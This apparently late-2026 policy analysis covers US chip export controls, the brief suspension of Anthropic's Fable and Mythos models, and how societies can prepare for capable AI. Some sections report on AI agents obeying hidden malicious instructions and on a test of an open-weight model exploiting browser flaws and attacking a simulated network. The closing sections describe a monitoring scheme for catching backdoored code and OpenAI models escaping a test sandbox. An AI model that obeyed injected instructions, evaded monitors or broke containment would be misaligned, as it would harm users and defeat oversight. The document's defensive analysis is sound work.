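The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies a deadline for adopting American rules on chipmaking equipment. It is one of three export control measures in the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026 and that the House could vote on it within days.

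As introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days of the act becoming law, officials list the equipment and the Chinese factories it covers. Diplomats start asking supplier countries to adopt matching controls at once.
2. By day 150, officials either certify to Congress that every supplier country has matched the controls, or name the countries that haven't. Matching means controlling the listed equipment across the whole of China, and refusing licences to supply or service the listed factories.
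3. The United States extends its own controls to equipment from any country on that list. Officials can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps to comply.
4. Washington can lift these controls once the ally complies, but has to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has backed out. The act expires after five years.

If the president signed the act on 31 December, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or in late August with the extension.

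The act could cover a foreign machine that contains any amount of controlled American content, or a chip presumably made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does. U.S. officials could also obstruct ASML's sales without Dutch consent by restricting American components, such as the light sources the company makes in San Diego for its machines.

The MATCH Act has changed since April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools but kept the one on DUV immersion machines. Senate Democrats' announcement, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, names five Chinese chipmakers whose factories would lose all foreign equipment and support: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers ChangXin and YMTC. Including ChangXin matters because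 memory is now Huawei's main bottleneck. Samsung and SK Hynix also have large memory factories in China, which a countrywide ban could affect unless the final text exempts them.

### What the pressure costs

The Dutch government has lobbied against the act for months. "We will not simply be told what to do," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November. He said that if the act passed, the Dutch would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a Dutch campaign to remove the act from the defence bill and win European support. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also said that allies should agree on export restrictions by consultation.

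Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). With 2025 sales of about €33 billion, that is about €6.5 billion a year, or €3.3 billion in gross profit at a margin of about half. The actual loss would be smaller, because the act wouldn't end every sale to China and ASML could sell some of the machines elsewhere. Memory makers in other countries are effectively sold out through 2027 and want to expand, so giving up Chinese orders would cost ASML less now than in a slump.

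In the short run, American pressure would probably get allies to tighten their controls. The Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own controls that year, and has tightened them several times since. In the long run, pressure gives ASML and its Japanese competitors a reason to replace American parts, and it could make allied officials less willing to share what they know about Chinese customers. Enforcement relies on that cooperation, since Dutch and Japanese companies keep the service records. CoCom, the Cold War export control group, avoided some of these problems because its members negotiated the control lists together.

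### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

Washington is also trying to persuade allies to buy and build together. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that began in December 2025, is meant to make the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to finished chips, less dependent on China. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration with the United States, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India joined in February 2026, and the EU joined at a summit on 25 June (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The summit brought in nine new parties according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), or ten according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

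Sources disagree about whether the Netherlands is a member. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it as one, along with the United Arab Emirates, but Hudson's account does not include the Netherlands among the December signatories. Elcano lists Taiwan, where TSMC is based, only as a guest.

The founding declaration is political and doesn't oblige members to refuse any particular sale to China. At the June summit, nearly three dozen countries also signed a declaration favoring policies that promote growth over strict AI regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers expected the initiative to become a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in chipmaking, while the State Department has always said it is more about AI than about chips. The initiative has not become such a club so far. Five months after the EU signed, the Dutch and the European Commission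 were publicly opposing the MATCH Act.

Pax Silica may help more with minerals. In 2025 China used rare earths to make Washington drop a licensing demand, so allies would find it easier to keep their export controls if they had other suppliers. New suppliers need protection because China can cut its prices until they go bankrupt. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the American company MP Materials $110 a kilogram for its main rare earth product for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. If the market price stayed at $60, the guarantee would cost the Pentagon $50 million a year for every 1,000 tonnes. Pax Silica's members could share such costs, though each would prefer the others to pay.

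The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, aims to increase foreign demand for American AI. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and those the US government selects can get federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. In a separate deal, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

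The number of chips running abroad, who uses them, and whether buyers renew their contracts are better measures of such a programme's success than announcements. Washington's own restrictions also work against the programme. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, yet in November 2026 the remote access rule made it one of five countries that need a licence for advanced American chips, because of smuggling.

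### The contest for third countries

Chinese companies have too few chips to serve the world from their own data centres. Open-weight models let them reach foreign users anyway, because those users supply the hardware, which is often Nvidia's. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) quotes a CNAS index which found that most countries with national AI projects adapt open-weight models to local data, at a fraction of the cost of training their own. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a Southeast Asian language model based on Alibaba's Qwen. It had based earlier models on American ones from Meta and Google. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration the following month.

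A downloaded Chinese model can spread its developer's political bias and security weaknesses and lead customers to the developer's paid services, even though it need not send data to Beijing and earns the developer nothing directly. In September 2025 CAISI found that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. That model is now old, but such weaknesses are a reason for governments to test any model they adopt.

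The obvious response is to publish better Western models. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, told the White House that America needed its own leading open-weight models as well as continued access to foreign ones. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others signed a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models create single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, and were pressing officials about the risks of Chinese open-weight models. Commercial interests help explain both positions, because Nvidia sells more chips if everyone can run good models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones.

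The strongest objection to publishing open-weight models is that nobody can recall the weights or stop users from removing the safeguards. How much a new release adds to this danger depends on what attackers can already download. On Raschka's index, Amazon's best open-weight model was 12 weeks further behind the frontier than Moonshot's in early December, so Amazon could close that gap without exceeding what is already available from Moonshot. It would have to test dangerous skills such as hacking separately, since models with similar overall scores can differ widely in them. Publishing a model well ahead of Moonshot's would win more customers but would also give attackers and China new capabilities.

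### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. The letter covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, the widely available Claude Fable 5 and the more specialised Claude Mythos 5, which was for approved institutions. Anthropic had to suspend access for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The suspension included Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even inside the country.

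CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' citizenship, because a payment card doesn't show it and one company's account may serve people of a dozen nationalities. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used them through the large cloud platforms also lost access, some in the middle of a task. Padmanabhan's *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other models kept running.

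Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, cite reports that the government acted because someone had bypassed the models' safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable returned to users abroad on 1 July, with tighter safeguards, after an absence of 18 full days.

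This was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running model. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, so the legal basis was open to question. But customers abroad had no practical remedy, and most contracts did not cover a withdrawal of access that the supplier could not legally reverse.

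France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski agree, noting that Washington published no criteria and at first exempted no allies. They expect more such orders because other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems, and a June executive order created a standing process for reviewing models before release.

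The immediate damage was limited because customers could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's. They mostly lost some months of progress and the time it took to switch. An order covering every American developer would do far more harm. A future order could also last longer. In June, American customers lost access too, which gave Washington a reason to settle the matter quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has since advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Once companies have such controls, an order can cut off allies without inconveniencing American voters.

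### What a country without a frontier laboratory can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski think only the United States and China can train frontier models independently. They recommend that other countries use a combination of cheaper measures, so that losing access to American models would weaken their defences without disabling them.

| Measure | Indicative cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | Mostly diplomatic | Washington can break its promise |
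| Running models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Costs rise steeply with use |
| Adapting open-weight models | Under $10 million per model | Someone else has to publish the original |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Skilled people leave |
| Legal control over data and audits | Modest | Does not supply a model |

The costs are Woodward and Rogoyski's and the weaknesses are assessments based on the evidence in this section.

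Negotiated access means getting Washington to publish its criteria, consult allies before acting, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy where it can't. Allies can bargain with what they have, particularly ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. But Washington can override its own written promises, so the most valuable assurance would be physical. For example, an American developer could keep a copy of its model in a secure data centre on allied territory, and the ally could use the model for hospitals, power grids and cyber defence if Washington cut off normal service. However, every extra copy gives spies another target.

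The cost of running models domestically depends on how people use them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Suppose a 64-chip unit produces 40,000 tokens a second and each chip costs $50,000 installed. A government with 100,000 staff who each use 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour day would need nine units, costing about $29 million. If each employee instead had agents using two million tokens a day, it would need 174 units, costing about $560 million. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate is therefore realistic for critical services and ordinary office use, but probably too low for a government that relies heavily on agents.

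Open-weight models provide a fallback that no government can switch off once a country has its own copy. The copy needs to be local because a foreign website or cloud company can withdraw a model at any time. Storing one is cheap, since K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Future supply is less certain because Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their best models, and Washington has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese ones.

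The fallback is also weaker at some kinds of security work. British and American government testers gave models 41 real flaws in a browser component and measured how far they could exploit them. K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had disabled some safeguards on the closed models, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. A defender using K3 could still sort alerts and review code, but might miss flaws that an attacker with a better model would find.

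Training a national model from scratch makes little sense as a substitute for access. Frontier training costs have grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a frontier run costs $1 billion now, and better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost of repeating a given run by three-quarters each year, a country with a fixed budget of $100 million could match what the leaders had trained 12 months earlier. It would be 17 months behind after one year and 21 months behind after two. On Raschka's index, the best open-weight model, which is free to download, was only about three months behind in early December.

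Whatever AI systems a country runs, it needs people who can test and adapt them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, most sharply in 2025, which gives other countries a better chance of keeping their own experts. They also warn governments not to neglect basic security, because a pound spent on fixing known weaknesses almost certainly protects more today than a pound spent on training models.

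### Europe's gigafactories and Britain's programme

The EU has the largest plan for pooling resources. Through its InvestAI programme, it aims to raise €200 billion for AI and help build four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a site of that size costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total, slightly fewer than the 550,000 they count at Colossus 2.

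If Europe buys chips as good as those at Colossus 2, one gigafactory could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. That is enough to train a capable European model, though Colossus 2 could do a run more than five times as large in the same time. The gigafactories would be more valuable for running models than for training them, because five sites in different countries could serve hospitals, companies and governments without the links needed to train a model across sites.

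Electricity costs European industry about twice as much as American industry, but the difference is small next to the cost of chips and buildings. A 150-megawatt site running all year uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours, so a price $80 higher per megawatt-hour would add about $105 million a year. Chips and buildings worth $4 billion, written off over five years, cost $800 million a year. Dependence on American chips is a bigger problem, since Europe would have to import nearly all of them. A gigafactory protects Europe if Washington withdraws access to a model, but not if Washington stops supplying chips, though chips already installed would keep working.

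An ally can expand its own computing capacity, as Britain is doing. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and its public AI capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of computing speed) within a year. Most of that capacity comes from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Britain has also launched a £500 million investment phase for its Sovereign AI Unit and plans a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030. A group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to train a national open-weight model, due in late 2026.

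Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has less than 0.5 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. It would take about a year and a half to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but could repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3, a model from late 2024, in three weeks. It can therefore support research, adapt models for national use and run a good open-weight model for essential services. Britain also has strong researchers and a respected AI Security Institute, yet its users lost access to Fable when everyone else did. More supercomputers of this size would not have prevented that, so Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic.

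### How coordination breaks down

Each supplier of chipmaking tools gains most by continuing to sell to China while the others stop. Suppose ending all servicing of China's advanced factories brought the allies a combined benefit of 100. If the Dutch received 5 of that and the ban cost them 10, the allies would gain 90 overall but the Dutch would lose 5. They would refuse unless others paid them at least 5 or threatened them with a larger loss. The MATCH Act relies mainly on threats, although it also directs officials to assess incentives for allies.

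Paying allies would be easier to defend because the burden is so uneven. Washington was approving large sales of AI chips to China while Congress was asking the Dutch to give up machine sales and service contracts. Allies can also suffer more from retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch suspended the order giving them control. If an alliance wants such a government to go further, it needs a plan for sharing scarce parts when China retaliates.

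Sudden American reversals make allied governments reluctant to accept these costs. In 2025 Washington reversed both the AI Diffusion Rule and its restriction on the H20 chip within about four months of announcing them. If a Dutch minister stopped ASML from servicing its customers' machines in 2027, a later American president could trade away the US controls, and ASML would have lost customers for nothing.

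Allies usually respond to this by securing an alternative rather than changing sides, as Europe did with satellite navigation. The United States had long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. For AI, Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback. They count only two producer states, so in effect they are advising American allies to keep a Chinese supplier.

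Washington could reduce that temptation by tying allies' cooperation on chipmaking tools to their access to American AI models. The Netherlands and Japan would stop servicing China's advanced factories and share information about suspicious customers. In return, Washington would promise 90 days' notice before restricting a model, except in an emergency, and guarantee that allied governments and critical services would keep access even during one. It would also agree not to license American companies to sell China the kinds of tools it had asked allies to withhold. Either side could still break the agreement, but it would lose something it values. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the 150 days before its deadline would be the time to negotiate this agreement.

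## Preparing society for capable AI in a rival's hands

Even if ASML stopped servicing China's chip factories, attackers would still have the models they have already downloaded. Governments therefore also need to limit the harm people can do with those models.

Officials can prepare by naming a particular harm, such as an AI-run attack that shuts down a hospital. They can then estimate when a rival, a criminal gang or the general public will have a model that can cause it, and strengthen the most likely targets before that date. "Capable AI" is too vague a threat to plan for, because hospitals and DNA suppliers need different defences by different dates.

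It is sometimes easy to forecast when frontier models will gain an ability. In early 2025 researchers extended the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and predicted that the best score would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within a year. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that they were largely right. Planners can estimate roughly when the public will have an ability by adding the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier. If an ability is expected to reach the frontier in March and the lag is four to seven months, the public would have it between July and October. Planners should use the earlier date, because progress can also come in sudden jumps.

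### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, provided the framework that many resilience plans follow. They describe a chain of events in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Export controls act on the first two links. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three:

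- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or more costly.
- **Defence** makes it less likely to succeed.
- **Remedy** limits the damage when it does succeed.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal designs and sell them abroad. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by giving few people access to the designs and requiring a colleague's approval to open them. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that buyers can't trust the stolen files.

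Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation to complement controls on the technology. Like Toner, they argue that these controls weaken as training gets cheaper. Their framework helps planners list possible measures but doesn't rank them. For cyber attacks, the ranking depends largely on which measures defenders can finish in time.

### What Kimi K3 could do

The best public evidence on hacking with a downloadable Chinese model is a joint British and American government assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) published on 23 July, a week after the model's release. The testers gave the model two very different tasks.

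ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and earns credit for intermediate stages such as crashing the program or reading its memory. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. K3 never reached the final stage, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. But zero successes in 41 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, which could be enough for an attacker with many flaws to try.

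The other task was to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave each model a foothold inside the network and up to 100 million tokens. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

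The simulated network had no security staff, didn't penalise models for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route to the target. CAISI therefore concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. A separate test, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also found that K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models but had no confirmed successes on the hardest problems. Moonshot has since published a stronger model, so these results probably understate the abilities of the models attackers can download now.

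A one-in-ten success rate is more dangerous than it sounds, because software can repeat the attempt. Ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so ten would cost $460.

Real defenders can interrupt those attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the defender detects and expels the attacker after a failed attempt with probability d, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

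s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))

If s is 10 per cent and d is 50 per cent, the attacker gets through 18 per cent of the time. If s rises to 65 per cent, about the rate of the strongest closed models, and d stays the same, the attacker gets through 79 per cent of the time. Monitoring therefore protects a network well against a model like K3 but poorly against its likely successors, so defenders also have to fix the flaws while the available models are still weak.

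### How long defenders had

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model had completed a simulated attack on a company from start to finish, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. By the end of July, anyone could download a model that sometimes did. If the two simulations were comparable, defenders had at most four months between the first public model with this ability and the first downloadable one.

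AISI's comparisons give a similar window. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best models from February on 70 short hacking tasks. On the simulated network, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. The table compares this four-to-seven-month window with the time common repairs take. Its times for passwords and old equipment are assumptions.

| Repair | Time needed | Fits in the window? |
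|---|---|---|
| Install an emergency fix | Hours or days | Yes |
| Replace default passwords and disconnect exposed services | Weeks | Yes |
| Move Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems to new encryption | Up to about seven months | Barely |
| Move American federal systems to new encryption | Until 2030 | No |
| Replace equipment with a 15-year life at the normal pace | 15 years, or 4 per cent in seven months | No |

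The quick repairs are useful because AI attackers have mostly used familiar weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and the group broke into a few of its targets. Chip controls could not have stopped the group, because it was using an American model.

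### Giving defenders the best models first

A developer can give defenders a strong model before releasing it to everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By late May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing flaws, and it is expanding access for trusted defenders (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period "a defender's window". OpenAI sells the tools it wants defenders to use in that window, but AISI's measurements support its basic claim.

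Access to Mythos Preview seems to help large companies find flaws in their software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the American technology firms that received the model with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to the others, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for finding flaws, found fewer in those firms' software and moved on to other companies' code, so some of the benefit spread to those companies.

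The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. If a company discloses 250 flaws instead of 100 and attackers exploit ten either way, the share falls from 10 to 4 per cent even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk's results are good evidence that defenders found more flaws before attackers did. They don't yet show that attacks became rarer, although attackers can't later use a fixed flaw against an up-to-date system.

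Volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software have had more trouble keeping up. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them. If those fixes took two months, maintainers working at the same pace would fix about 340 flaws, or roughly a fifth, in seven months. The true pace is probably faster, because many of the reports were new. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of fixes suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

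In October Anthropic widened access to its bug-hunting AI and reorganised that access into three tiers, but fixing the bugs is still the bottleneck, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Governments and AI companies could help more by paying software maintainers and sending them a tested fix with each bug report.

### The cost of hurried patching

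Publishing a fix can put anyone who doesn't install it in more danger. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and Google reports that they now use AI to do it (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Organisations therefore have to install fixes quickly, and they have many more to install. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

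Emergency fixes to basic software are often installed within hours, before anyone has tested them fully. On 17 November an internal National Security Agency (NSA) network that carries classified information went down. The agency said the outage happened during routine maintenance, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the rush to patch PHP, a programming language behind many websites, after an alert in October. Microsoft traced part of its worldwide outage on 11 November to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, though it didn't say what the fix was for.

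Other failures that month may have been unrelated to patching. Nobody has publicly blamed a security fix for the network fault that grounded American flights for more than four hours on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its banking delays. The government says there is no sign the outages are connected.

A hospital can weigh the risk that a fix fails against the risk of an attack while it tests the fix. Suppose a failed fix would cost $1 million, and a week of testing cuts the chance of failure from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Testing then saves $18,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $20 million, the hospital should test first unless the chance of one during that week is above 0.09 per cent. Testing first is reasonable for most flaws, because researchers and companies had disclosed about 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November and attackers were known to have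 used only 1,363. If attackers are already using a flaw against hospitals, the hospital should install the fix at once.

A large organisation can reduce both risks by installing a fix on 1 per cent of its machines, watching them for a few hours and then moving on to the rest, with a quick way to undo the change. This doesn't help with old equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes. A hospital can't replace every scanner in seven months, but it can start with the ones that must stay connected and put the others on a separate network with no route to the internet.

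### The cryptography disclosures

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

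Much of today's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. A faster way of reversing such a calculation would threaten every system that uses it, and no ordinary software fix would help. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common method (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

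American and British officials say there is no immediate threat. But the companies say in their statement that laboratories outside America are doing such research too. If the American laboratories made the discovery in October and Chinese laboratories are six months behind, Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses in April 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so they might be slightly late. An executive order this year brought the federal government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Britain's original timetable also ran to 2035, according to NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*. The October date is a guess, and a lag measured on benchmarks may not apply to mathematical discoveries. Announcing that weaknesses exist may also encourage others to look for them.

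The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. If a hospital needs four years to change its encryption and its records must stay private for 20, the old encryption has to hold for 24 years to protect the last records that use it. Organisations should start with the information that has to stay secret longest.

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA recommends organisations list everywhere they use encryption vulnerable to quantum computers, update the systems that issue digital certificates, decide what to do with equipment they can't patch, and move web services to a modern protocol. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology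 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster transition.

The new standards may also have weaknesses. In the same week, Anthropic published unrelated research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them. The company said its method doesn't break them in practice, but it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. An organisation that rushes one new algorithm into all its systems might have to redo the work in a few years. Otto therefore stresses designing systems so that engineers can easily replace an algorithm. Systems can also combine an old and a new method when they agree on a secret key, so that an eavesdropper has to break both.

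The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, recommends that most users replace their encryption at a measured pace and that those with sensitive data or critical systems move faster. That advice is sensible after November's outages, because a mistake during the replacement can lock an organisation out of its own systems.

### Biological threats

Defenders against disease have much less control over what they protect, because nobody can send a fix to every human body. This makes the barriers an attacker would face outside the computer especially important.

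Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customers are. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it denies an attacker a material that no AI model can supply. It works only if nearly every company does it, since an attacker can order from one that doesn't. Many suppliers screen voluntarily. A 2024 American framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the White House ordered a rewrite.

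Screening software also has to keep up with AI design tools. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that such tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening programs missed them. The researchers had warned the software's makers beforehand, and an update caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions.

If screening fails, early detection limits the damage. When infections double every four days, an outbreak of 1,000 infections grows to about 11,000 in two weeks. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater from cities and aircraft. This method works even when the first patients appear to have flu.

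Stockpiles of protective equipment can protect people until a vaccine is ready. The first Covid vaccine was authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Reusable respirators for 10 million essential workers would cost $300 million, assuming $30 each, and would keep power stations, hospitals and food suppliers running during an outbreak of an airborne disease that nobody had predicted. Stockpiles also help in natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if AI never helps anybody build a biological weapon.

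### Elections

For elections, the evidence favours preparing to investigate and recover over starting a large new programme. Models that can produce convincing fake speech and video are already public, so keeping chips from China would not remove them. Showing that a fake changed a result is much harder than showing that somebody made one. Bernardi and colleagues recommend transparent investigations and, in extreme cases, rerunning the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for various reasons. They also warn that once people know how good fakes are, politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as false. Election officials therefore need a trusted way to authenticate their own announcements, and rules on who can order a rerun and on what evidence.

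### Using a rival's models safely

A country can also come to depend on its rival's AI by choice, because Chinese open-weight models are cheap and good. A company that builds its products on one needs to be able to switch to another model if either government cuts off the supply.

A layer of software between a company's products and its AI models makes it easier to switch between models. The products send every request to the layer in a standard form, and the layer translates it for whichever model the company is using. But models respond differently to the same instructions, so the company also needs its own test tasks and a second model that has already passed them. The company could send 5 per cent of ordinary requests to the second model to check that it still works before an emergency forces a switch.

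A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines can keep its data out of China, but the model may still be unsafe, like the DeepSeek model that often obeyed hidden malicious instructions. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 also covered security and safeguards, which buyers should check along with ability. Moonshot warns that its K3 model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits.

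No test can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, because the model might misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase or date. A company can instead have a trusted model check the untrusted model's work. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in 2023 with code from GPT-4, which they had instructed to insert hidden flaws. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, rated how suspicious each program looked. Under their design, people would review the most suspicious programs.

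The method works best against a model that has to misbehave repeatedly. If the checker and reviewers have an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each harmful action, a model has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting away with three in a row. But it has a 20 per cent chance of getting away with one, which is too high if that one action could be catastrophic. A company therefore shouldn't let an untrusted model make irreversible changes to a power grid or a payment system without a person's approval.

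The company should also restrict what the model can reach and test those restrictions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from what it thought was an isolated test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a failure of containment, and any organisation can work on containment without owning a frontier model.

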